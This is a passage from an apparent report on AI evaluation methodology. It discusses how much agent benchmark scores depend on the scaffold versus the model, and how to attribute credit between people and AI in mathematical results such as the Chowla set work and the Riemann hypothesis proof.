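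Public results like these come from scaffolds that differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a crossed experiment, in which each model runs in several scaffolds and each scaffold runs several models. They gave 100 programming tasks to three models in three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold did not retry, check the model's work or shorten the record. The improved scaffold added retries and shortened the record, and the full scaffold also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

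| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold added 8.5 to 13 points, while the gap between the best and worst model in any one scaffold was at most 5. Each model came first in one of the three scaffolds, though some gaps were small enough that chance could explain the order. The scaffold made more difference than the model in large part because Zhang and colleagues picked models that scored close together on a coding leaderboard and designed the scaffolds to be very different. They limit their thesis to comparable models and don't claim that the same ratio holds elsewhere.

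In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data on 18 models to predict each agent's accuracy. The price of the run and the benchmark alone explained about 52 per cent of the variation. Adding the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the model did. However, stronger models tend to cost more, so price had probably already accounted for part of the difference between models. The leaderboard also used most of its scaffolds on only one benchmark each, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. The safest reading is that the choice of scaffold matters a great deal for a given budget. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

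Scaffolds may affect how much text a model processes more than how often it succeeds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Switching scaffolds changed the amount of text a model processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed its success rate by no more than 8 percentage points.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports larger differences in accuracy. Starace tested each of five models with each of three scaffolds on general assistance tasks, such as finding a fact on the web and calculating with it. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 6 points. The most capable of the three Claude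 models gained the most from a better scaffold on these tasks, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The tools may explain part of the difference between scaffolds, because the simplest scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor.

### An equation for model and scaffold

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applies item response theory, which earlier served to separate people's skill from the difficulty of questions, to agents. The data are the results of 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. For run a and task j, the equation is

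logit P(run a solves task j) = β₀ + μ + γ + δ − xβ − ε.

The logit of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 when P is 50 per cent, about 1.1 at 75 per cent and about 2.2 at 90 per cent. It lets the effects add up without ever predicting a success rate above 100 per cent. The other terms are as follows:

- β₀ is the starting level, the same for every run and task.
- μ is the model's contribution, the same in every run that uses that model.
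- γ is the scaffold's contribution, the same in every run that uses that scaffold.
- δ is whatever remains of the run's ability once the model and scaffold have had their say, and Bulut calls it the pair term.
- xβ is the part of the task's difficulty that recorded features explain, in this case which software project the task comes from.
- ε is the rest of the task's difficulty.

Suppose β₀ is 0, the model contributes 1.5, the scaffold 0.5 and the pair −0.2, and the task's difficulty is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Subtracting the difficulty from the sum of the other terms gives 1.0, which corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of success. With an average scaffold (γ = 0) and the same pair term, the result would be 0.5 and the chance 62 per cent.

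The pair term is negative when a model does worse in a scaffold than expected from their separate records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, 53 per cent, in a scaffold from the company EPAM. GPT-4o solved only 26 per cent in that scaffold, compared with 38 to 39 per cent in two others. The Shapley value would split such an interaction equally between model and scaffold, but Bulut reports it separately. The term also includes the effects of luck and unrecorded differences, such as a newer scaffold version or more attempts.

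Bulut then estimates the variances of μ, γ and δ and expresses each as a share of their total. Across all 166 runs, the model accounts for 53 per cent of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38 and the pair for 9.

The split between model and scaffold is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a model and a scaffold have only run together and their joint contribution is 2, the model may have contributed all, half or none of it. Running more tasks would not help, because each result would still measure the two together. The software divides the 2 roughly in proportion to how much models and scaffolds seem to vary in general, so for most of these runs the method's assumptions determine the division.

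To get a crossed design, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold ran only one model, until no such runs were left. The remaining 35 runs cover 10 models and 10 scaffolds. The model accounts for 81 per cent, the scaffold for 14 and the pair for 5. The intervals are wide (54 to 93 per cent for the model and 2 to 39 per cent for the scaffold), so the earlier figure of 38 per cent for the scaffold is still just possible.

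Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better evidence. It has 89 command-line tasks, usually attempted five times each, and more than half of its 55 models ran in several scaffolds. The shares are 88, 8 and 4 per cent, with an interval of only 4 to 14 per cent for the scaffold. Bulut also used the equation to predict the scores of runs left out when fitting it, where the model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs. The average error was 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 when the prediction was the average of the same model's other runs, so knowing the scaffold helped only a little.

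None of these shares measures a causal effect, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together. A team that can afford the best model may also build the best scaffold.

### Why the shares disagree

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their thesis would be in tension with this line of research if scaffolds turned out to vary less than models across benchmarks. Bulut's crossed results seem to show this. Both can still be right, because the share of variance attributed to scaffolds or models depends on which systems an evaluator compares.

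Take two models that score 40 and 60 in a plain scaffold, and a better scaffold that adds 10 points to each.

| | Plain scaffold | Better scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Stronger model | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 55 |

The models' averages lie 10 points either side of 55, which gives a variance of 10² = 100. The scaffolds' averages lie 5 points either side, which gives 5² = 25. The model's share is 100 / 125 = 80 per cent.

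If the weaker model is replaced with one that scores 56 in the plain scaffold and 66 in the better one, the models' averages are 61 and 65. Each is 2 points from the middle, so their variance is 4. The model's share of the variance falls to 4 / 29, or about 14 per cent, even though the scaffold still adds 10 points and the stronger model hasn't changed.

The same thing happened within Bulut's data. Between the full set of SWE-bench runs and the crossed part, the scaffold's variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the model's rose from 1.66 to 5.11. The scaffold's share of the variance dropped from 38 to 14 per cent mostly because the models in the crossed part differ more from one another. If the model's variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share would have been 30 per cent.

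In Wang and colleagues' medical tasks, too, whether the model or the scaffold mattered more could depend on which models they counted. On questions about long patient histories, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model across all five models, but 1.45 times as much across the three they treated as their main models.

The table collects the shares from the studies above. Those in the first row were calculated here from Zhang and colleagues' nine scores and do not appear in their paper. Bulut's shares are on the logit scale and the others are on the scale of the scores, so small differences between rows mean little.

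| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 similar models in 3 scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% | Included in pair |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% | Included in pair |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, crossed part | 81% | 14% | 5% | Included in pair |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88% | 8% | 4% | Included in pair |
| Wang and colleagues, 5 models in 5 scaffolds | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

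A component with a small share can still have a large effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scaffold's 8 per cent share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.47 on the logit scale. Switching from an average scaffold to one a standard deviation better would raise the chance of success on a task from 50 to about 62 per cent. This gain of about 12 points is more useful than the share for deciding whether to change scaffolds.

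Stating differences in points also makes it easier to see what a study compared. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 research tasks, found that moving the model HY4 from one scaffold to another raised its score by 11 points, whereas changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by only 5 to 6 points. The scaffold comparison involved one model and two scaffolds, and the model comparisons involved closely related models, in one case HY4 and a version called HY4 Flash. A laboratory that already uses HY4 could conclude that its scaffold deserves attention, but not that scaffolds matter twice as much as models.

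### Which tools to count as the model's own

An evaluator who wants a score for the model must decide which tools to leave connected, and that depends partly on who supplies them. If a developer builds web search into its model's service, every user has it, so a test without it would not measure the product people use. There is less reason to include a search tool that the tester wrote, unless users could easily add one like it. But bundled tools make it harder to compare models. Two of Starace's scaffolds had a search tool that was nominally the same for every model but used each developer's own search service where one was available, so a difference between the models' scores could partly reflect a difference between search services.

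It also matters whether the tool was built for the task. A Python interpreter is useful for thousands of tasks and wasn't designed for a particular benchmark. By the substitution rule introduced earlier, a success that needs only such ordinary tools can count as the model's. Specialised tools and scaffolds may do the hard part of the work, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that those made for one benchmark might not do well on anything else. General scaffolds, in contrast, may handle a particular task badly. On the *DeltaScience* tasks that required planning a chemical synthesis with specialist software, HY4 scored 12.7 out of 100 in one scaffold and 0 in the other, but the second scaffold couldn't operate the software properly, so the 0 is weak evidence about HY4's ability in chemistry.

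The last consideration is whether the model chooses to use the tool. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents download trade records from an unreliable service. A good agent retries failed requests, removes duplicates, leaves out the rows of totals and submits the rest. Two leading models both scored 97.5 on this test, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold was retrying, removing duplicates and submitting automatically, so there was almost nothing left for a model to get right or wrong. (The scoring was also faulty, since invented records earned as much as correct ones.)

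Their rule is that a score may count as the model's only if the scaffold leaves the model every decision the benchmark is meant to measure. Otherwise, the evaluator should either let the model make those decisions or report the score as a joint result of the model and scaffold. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues let eight models make these decisions and compared the submitted records with the true ones, the models' average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1.

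But leaving every decision to the model can also give it more mechanical work. Here it had to write out the whole cleaned set of records itself. Llama-3.3-70B retrieved most of the rows when the scaffold wrote out the records, and submitted an empty file when it didn't. Its score of zero therefore reflects both its ability to make the decisions and its ability to copy out the records. An evaluator can separate the two, as this study tried to, by adding an intermediate scaffold that does the mechanical work and leaves the decisions to the model.

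### Leaked answers

Some scaffolds put worked demonstrations into the prompt. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and someone mistakenly takes ten demonstrations from it. A model that could solve 50 of the tasks, including 5 of those ten, may now score 55. A weaker model that could solve none of the ten gains 10 points. Gains of this size can reorder a leaderboard, and in Bulut's equation they would count towards γ as if they came from a good scaffold. The evaluator can find the leak by comparing the demonstrations with the test set, and can correct the score by excluding the ten tasks.

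Search tools can also leak answers, as the copied chemistry answer in an earlier example showed. Starace's study runs this risk because its questions have public answers and all three scaffolds could reach the web. A scaffold that searches more thoroughly might seem better at solving problems because it finds more of the published solutions, and readers could only tell by checking the record of each run. Starace had planned a further test on questions with secret answers but did not carry it out. *DeltaScience* is more secure because it keeps its tasks private and stores the reference answers and grading programs where the agent can't reach them.

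### Models trained inside a scaffold

Assuming that a model is the same in every scaffold is less safe if its developer trained it in one of them. Guo, Hao and colleagues describe a trend of training models to plan, use tools and check their own work, tasks that scaffolds previously handled. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on a benchmark that involves reproducing scientific results. They speculate that Anthropic may train the models inside Claude Code and adapt Claude Code to the models, but add that their data can't show whether this explains the result.

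If it does, the extender has changed the extendee after all. A model trained for months with one set of tools may use others less well, just as a translator who depends on a program does worse without it. A test in an unfamiliar scaffold would then measure something like A[∅], the extendee after losing its extender, and would understate what the model can do for most of its users. The advantage of a familiar scaffold would appear in the pair term of Bulut's equation, but only if the model had also run in other scaffolds. In *DeltaScience*, GPT-6.2 ran only in OpenAI's Codex and Kimi K3.1 Pro only in Kimi Code. HY4 was the only one of the ten models to run in two scaffolds. For the other nine, the ranking compares combinations of model, tools and scaffold.

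### Reference scaffolds, crossed tests and disclosure

The simplest proposal is to run every model in one fixed reference scaffold. Bulut recommends this for comparing models and tested it with data from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where many models ran both in a reference scaffold called Terminus 2 and in others. Bulut estimated the models' abilities from the other scaffolds alone, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the Terminus 2 results for the 25 models that had both. A single neutral scaffold can therefore rank a varied group of models quite well.

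It is less dependable when the models are close or the scaffold suits some better than others. On τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of the benchmark's four scaffolds and came last of three models in another. They ran only 15 tasks for each combination of model and scaffold, so this difference could be due to chance.

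Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how far a ranking would survive a change of tasks and scaffolds. Their reliability coefficient runs from 0, for a ranking that is all noise, to 1. On nine benchmarks, it was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models inside them. Adding tasks hardly helps with the models. Even with infinitely many tasks, the coefficient can't exceed

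V(model) / [V(model) + V(pair) / n],

where V(model) is the variance between models, V(pair) is the variance of the interactions between models and scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds in which each model runs. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have raised the coefficient by less than 0.1 on every benchmark, and on one of them only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues therefore advise evaluators who want to rank models to pay for more scaffolds before they pay for more tasks.

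Crossing models with scaffolds multiplies the number of runs, but each run can use fewer tasks. Bulut tested a method that matches each task to the current estimate of the agent's ability, since tasks that are far too easy or too hard provide little information. After 25 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, the predicted success rate was on average within 3.2 points of the full result. Evaluators also don't have to test every combination of model and scaffold. The smallest design that Zhang and colleagues accept has two models and two scaffolds, with the tasks, computing environment and stopping rules held constant.

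An evaluator with several scores for each model still has to choose which to report. Gundlach and colleagues suggest reporting the score in the scaffold people will use if the aim is to predict ordinary performance, and the best score from several scaffolds if the aim is to find the most a model can do. The best of several scores partly reflects luck, so it would be sensible to pick the scaffold using one set of tasks and report the score on another.

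Disclosure takes the least effort of the proposals, and the others depend on it. Zhang and colleagues want every score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold under seven headings, including its tools, step limits, retry rules and the points that require human approval. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a template with four parts (identity, policy, budget and trace) and separates the model from both its scaffold and its "world", the information and outside tools available to it.

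The SWE-bench files that Bulut used show how much information is missing at present. Of the 166 runs, 34 had no model name. Repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold names had results that differed by more than chance would explain, presumably because the names didn't record differences in version or number of attempts. In two further runs, the file of individual results contradicted the reported score. One of these files marked every task as unsolved, although the reported score was 69.6 per cent. Including those two runs would have made the variance of the pair term more than five times as large, so a filing error would have looked like a strong interaction between models and scaffolds.

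## Human help in results credited to AI

People can also extend an AI, for example when a mathematician answers a model's questions, or collaborate with it by setting the direction of the work. Headlines usually name only the model, so readers rarely learn who chose the problem or discarded the bad answers.

### What people contribute

*Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues* (2026) documents this kind of help in unusual detail. For the paper, Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues worked on a group theory problem with a version of Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates, reviews and ranks research ideas.

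A clock face with six hours, numbered 0 to 5, illustrates the problem. The order of a number is the fewest copies of it that add up to 0 on the clock. The number 2 has order 3, because 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is 0 here, while 1 and 5 have order 6. A Chowla set is one where every member's order is larger than the size of the set. Aliabadi and colleagues asked how large such a set can be. On this clock the answer is two, because each member of a set of three would need an order of at least 4, and only 1 and 5 qualify.

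The table lists what the mathematicians did. The right-hand column, which is not from their paper, gives a mistake that someone who saw only the finished theorems might make.

| Contribution | What the mathematicians did | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Picked a question that nobody seemed to have studied | Expecting equal success on any open problem |
| Breaking it up | Followed two broad prompts with narrower ones, each on one subproblem | Thinking the system planned the project |
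| Hinting | Suggested a starting point and gave a simple lower bound | Thinking the system would have started there anyway |
| Selecting | Rejected incorrect suggestions and chose which directions to pursue | Thinking most of the output was this good |
| Repairing | Added missing conditions and filled gaps in proofs | Thinking the output was ready to publish |
| Checking | Went through every argument | Thinking the system knew which of its proofs were right |

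The choice of problem is particularly easy to overlook because it happens before the first prompt. The mathematicians wanted a question whose answer the system could not have memorised. The first author searched the literature and posted the question on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, and got no reply. This makes copying unlikely. But it also means the problem had not resisted years of effort by experts, so the system's success is weak evidence about its chances with a famous conjecture.

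### Selecting among attempts

The effect of selection is the easiest to calculate, as with the twenty drafts of a wedding speech. Suppose that a model succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts at a problem, and that a person who can recognise a success looks through 20 attempts. The chance that at least one is successful is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Someone who can't tell good attempts from bad ones and picks at random will still succeed only 10 per cent of the time.

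The 88 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest also averages 10 per cent, but 20 attempts at each problem would not raise its score. Most models are probably somewhere in between. An evaluator should therefore measure success with one attempt and with 20 on the same problems, instead of calculating one from the other.

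The calculation also assumes that the person never misjudges an attempt. Twenty attempts contain on average 2 successes and 18 failures. A person who accepts 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures would accept 1.8 of each, so half of what they accept would be wrong. Mathematicians can avoid this by having the model write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

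People can choose which problems to report, as well as which attempts. If a model solves 10 per cent of the problems it gets, someone who gives it 20 problems has the same 88 per cent chance of at least one success. A reader who hears only about that success can't tell whether the model tried one problem or 20.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems and that the results fell into 372 groups. The model therefore made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27 per cent solve special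 cases. About 234 results are therefore full solutions, which is just under 6 per cent of the problems tried.

People also seem to have given little help while the model worked. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that spends longer on each answer. Leech and colleagues conclude that OpenAI can't have used the teams of thousands of agents it had used before.

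However, a single prompt can contain a bare statement of the problem or a page of advice on how to solve it, and someone can send the same prompt many times. OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check most of the results for hints.

The choice of problems also affects the success rate. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 per cent with a success rate of 45 per cent that OpenAI had announced earlier. We can't tell how much of that difference is due to the model without knowing how each set of problems was chosen.

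One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that this result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. The description of a typical result is therefore not a reliable guide to how much help the model had with this one.

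Some human help also came after the model had finished. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. About 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs. For these, nobody has to check the individual steps, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2, except for some well-understood ones. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes steering the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and then finding the right situation in which to apply them. After that,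 he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

In this account, Claude did more than routine calculation. The proof links a long chain of mathematical constructions, and Alpöge singles out Claude's proposal for the chain's length as a step that would astonish other mathematicians. Under the control rule, which attributes work according to who chooses, directs and corrects it, the early work belongs mainly to Alpöge. The later work is harder to assign because Alpöge acknowledges that Claude knew parts of the mathematics better than he did.

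In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) objects to the widespread impression that AI solved the problem alone. He writes that Alpöge guided the work extensively over months, which fits Alpöge's account, although the timeline of the proof itself covers only 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. Marcus also writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it unaided, but he did not test this.

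Besides the work of Alpöge and Claude, the proof drew on a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, which is where the timeline begins. Claude compiled the timeline afterwards and so wrote much of the history of its own collaboration with Alpöge, who paraphrased some parts that he did not know well.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files of the Lean proof compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. The proof is therefore correct, but these checks can't show who contributed what, because a checker accepts any valid step, whether a person or a model thought of it.

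In an earlier case, according to Anthropic, Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but found another result about the zeta function while trying. It offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work, while another staff member worked with Claude on a Lean version. Alpöge's documented role here was to examine a finished result, whereas he helped to find the result in the later proof.

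### Guidance before a search begins

People can also guide an AI before it starts work. Suppose a company announces that hundreds of AI agents searched DNA databases for a day and found a new family of enzymes. An outside biologist objects that people must have told the agents where to look. A laboratory test could confirm that the enzymes work, but, like a computer check of a proof, it would not show who found them.

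The number of agents and hours describes only the search itself. Attributing the discovery also requires knowing who decided which kinds of enzyme to look for and who picked this family from the agents' candidates. If the instructions already pointed to a promising family, people had done part of the discovery before the search started. The agents' original instructions and a full list of their candidates would be the best evidence.

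### Scales of autonomy

The simplest way to record who did what is a scale of autonomy, which might run from an AI that looks up references, through one that works out steps under direction, to one that takes a problem and returns a finished result. Such a scale is easy to read, but it combines things that can vary separately. For most of OpenAI's manuscripts, for example, the model was highly autonomous in solving the problem but had no part in choosing it.

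*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) proposes separate scales for each stage of research. The scales were written for information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression) but apply to other mathematics too.

| Stage | Levels |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | F-0: people supply it. F-1: the AI refines it in a way that changes the research. F-2: the AI originates it |
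| Finding a solution | S-0: direct prompting. S-1: a sustained exchange between people and AI. S-2: an automated search or a team of agents |
| Checking the reasoning | A-0: nobody has checked all of it. A-1: the authors have. A-2: an outside expert has. A-3: a proof assistant such as Lean has |
| Checking calculations | N-0: the proof needs none. N-1: ordinary numerical evidence. N-2: a rigorous certificate. N-3: someone has reproduced the certificate or formally verified it |
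| Explaining the result | T-0: mainly the AI. T-1: authors revise the AI's text. T-2: people lead |

A proof can reduce a theorem to a finite calculation, so checking the reasoning and checking the calculations need separate scales. Even a perfect calculation doesn't prove the theorem if the reduction is wrong, so Tian and Narayanan judge the whole proof by its weakest essential part.

On these scales, a typical OpenAI manuscript would be F-0 and S-0, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be F-0 and S-1. These labels are not Tian and Narayanan's. Both can reach A-3. "AI proved it" would hide the difference between S-0 and S-1. But S-1 only identifies the kind of collaboration, not how much the person mattered. It covers both a mathematician who supplies every important idea and one whose suggestions all turn out to be useless.

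Applying the labels also takes judgement. The Chowla project fits both S-1 and S-2, because a mathematician exchanged ideas with a system that ran its own automated tournaments between candidate proofs. For mixed cases, Tian and Narayanan recommend naming whichever mechanism made the material contribution, but people often disagree about which one did. They do mark a label with an asterisk when they inferred it rather than found it in the authors' own account.

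Tian and Narayanan reject the use of percentages to divide credit between people and AI. Suppose a person spends ten hours on a one-page reduction, and an AI then spends three hours on the 50-page proof that the reduction makes possible. The person's share is 77 per cent by time and 2 per cent by length, but neither figure reflects that there would be no proof without the reduction. Tian and Narayanan prefer to describe the important parts of a result one by one, because a short lemma may have removed the main obstacle.

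### Where each idea came from

Aliabadi and colleagues listed the AI and human contributions in a table with 16 entries, one for each main component of their paper. Each entry describes what the AI produced, how they used it in the paper, and what people added. Only the entry for the numerical plots lists no AI contribution.

The table separates kinds of help that a single percentage would combine. For example, Co-Scientist produced the central formula in response to the first broad prompt. The formula gives the size of the largest possible Chowla set as m, the largest number such that at least m elements have an order above m. On the six-hour clock, four numbers have an order above 2 but only two have an order above 3, so m is 2. The mathematicians checked the proof and tidied the notation. For the results on how the size of these sets changes as the clock gets larger, the system only suggested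 directions, and people supplied or substantially repaired the arguments. Aliabadi and colleagues mention an estimate that about 80 per cent of the useful content came from the AI, but decline to treat it as a measurement.

Even a careful table can leave the origin of an idea unclear. One entry concerns Chowla subspaces, a version of the problem for a different mathematical structure. It credits Co-Scientist with translating the definition and the mathematicians with judging the translation meaningful. But according to the paper, its first author had introduced that definition in 2025, and the system found his online posts about the problem during its searches. The system may have worked out the translation itself, taken it from the web, or done some of each.

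The paper acknowledges that the boundary between AI output and human repair is sometimes unclear, and the table reflects the authors' interpretation of their logs. Two of the six authors work at Google, whose system they were assessing. The table is good evidence of which ideas appeared in the system's output, but it can't establish whether the mathematicians would have found the formula without the system, or whether the system would have found it without their prompt.

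### Who shaped the goal

Going through logs by hand is slow. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) present CoTrace, a program that uses language models to do it. CoTrace tracks who shaped the goals of the work as well as who carried them out. This distinction matters when a student types every word of an essay but takes its central argument from a chatbot.

CoTrace first splits a conversation into small actions and labels each as shaping, executing or other. Shaping means proposing a goal, an idea or a requirement. The program then lists the requirements that the finished work has to meet, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and records who created or changed each one. Finally, a language model judges whether each action influenced each requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. The contribution of speaker p in role ρ to requirement r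 is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r),

where I is the influence score and the sum runs over all of p's actions a in that role.

Suppose a direct influence scores 1 and an indirect one 0.5. A user asks for a chart of sales by region, and the model draws it. The user sees that two regions are blank and asks the model to label them "no data". For that requirement, the user gets 1 for shaping. The model gets 0.5 because the user got the idea from its chart, but that 0.5 counts as execution because the model was only carrying out a request.

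Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models accounted for only 11 to 26 per cent of the shaping, depending on the task, and for nearly all of the execution. Their share of the shaping rose as the goals became more specific. They rarely influenced the overall aim but contributed much more to individual requirements, especially technical details that users seldom mention. In data analysis, the models eventually created more requirements than the users did.

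The range of 11 to 26 per cent probably understates the models' influence on what people wanted. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had created and found that the AI's most common influence, in 60 per cent of cases, was producing something that prompted the user to ask for more. The formula would normally count this as execution, as in the example of the chart. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

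Comparing chat models with agents shows why one scale of autonomy isn't enough. The agents did more of the work on their own but created a smaller share of the requirements. In data analysis, chat models created 47 per cent of the requirements, while agents in a separate set of conversations created under 6 per cent. The agents' share was also smaller in writing and planning.

People don't seem to judge their own contributions well. Kim and colleagues showed ten participants an analysis of their own conversations, and the participants' ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a five-point scale. The researchers take this as evidence that people had misjudged their contributions. The result is suggestive, but the sample is small, and a confident analysis might have changed participants' minds even if it was wrong.

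### What a transcript can't show

People who checked CoTrace's labels agreed with them more than 90 per cent of the time. But a person and a program that read the same conversation can agree on a plausible but false account of influence. Suppose a mathematician writes "try a determinant", and the model's next message contains a proof that uses one. The transcript shows that the suggestion came first, but not whether the model was about to try a determinant anyway.

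Transcripts also leave things out. The mathematician may have abandoned five earlier conversations and learned from each what not to ask. They may also have drawn on years of reading to choose the problem. But their hint may have come from something the model wrote the week before. Keeping every conversation, including the failures, would fill some of these gaps, but it wouldn't show what would have happened without the hint.

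An evaluator can measure the effect of a human's hint by running the AI again without it. The evaluator cuts the transcript just before the hint, lets the same model continue many times from there, and compares the results with those of runs that include the hint. If 12 of 20 runs succeed with the hint and 2 of 20 without it, the hint raised the success rate from about 10 to 60 per cent. This is uplift with the roles reversed, because the AI alone is the baseline. Some runs should replace the hint with an irrelevant remark, to check whether any interruption makes the model reconsider.

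Hints can hide one another's value when they point to the same idea, just as the translator and the program hid each other's on the passages they shared.

| Hints in the prompt | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Both | 12 |
| Only the first | 12 |
| Only the second | 12 |
| Neither | 2 |

Only the runs without both hints reveal that the person's help mattered a great deal.

Failed reruns are hard to interpret. If the model fails in all 20 runs without hints, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. A hundred independent failures would be stronger evidence, because even a model with a 5 per cent success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in that many attempts. An experimenter would therefore need many failed runs, each with as much computation as the original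 work, to support Marcus's claim that AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone.

The reruns also have to use the same model, without access to the published answer. If someone repeats the Riemann experiment with a newer model, that model may have been trained on the proof. Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's problems on the original model unless the company gives them access. Claude's earlier failure to resolve the Riemann hypothesis is the closest thing to a run without Alpöge's guidance, but it is a poor comparison because the later work could build on OpenAI's result of 6 October and may have used a better model.

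This remedy is less necessary for most of OpenAI's manuscripts. If their prompts contained only the problem, the original runs already had no hints, and publishing the remaining prompts would be enough to show that.

Another rerun could have someone else provide the human help. Marcus quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who credits Alpöge with making the right choices at the right time. If a dozen other number theorists, given the same model and six weeks, also reached a proof, guidance of that quality would be fairly common among specialists. If none did, the proof would be weak evidence of what Claude can achieve with anyone else.

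## Choosing what to test for the decision at hand

How much it matters that Claude had Alpöge's help depends on who is asking. A number theorist who wants to work with Claude needs to know what Claude and Alpöge could do together, while a company that plans to leave Claude running on open problems overnight needs to know what Claude can do without a mathematician. They therefore need different units of evaluation (the component or combination that receives the score).

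### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two tests of programs that mark suspicious areas on medical images. In a standalone test, the program marks images without a clinician, and the evaluator compares its marks with the truth, which might come from a biopsy or a later examination. In a reader study, clinicians interpret images with and without the program.

The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) recommends a standalone test for every new computer-assisted detection program. Sometimes no reader study is needed as well. For example, a company that has updated its own program can run both versions on the same images, and may not need a reader study if the new version finds more abnormalities without making more false marks, and its marks fall in similar places. In most other cases the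 company should expect to run a reader study, because the FDA considers the reader "an integral part of the diagnostic process". These are recommendations, but the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) cites a binding regulation for one class of programs, including those that search mammograms for breast cancer, which requires developers to show that the program improves readers' performance.

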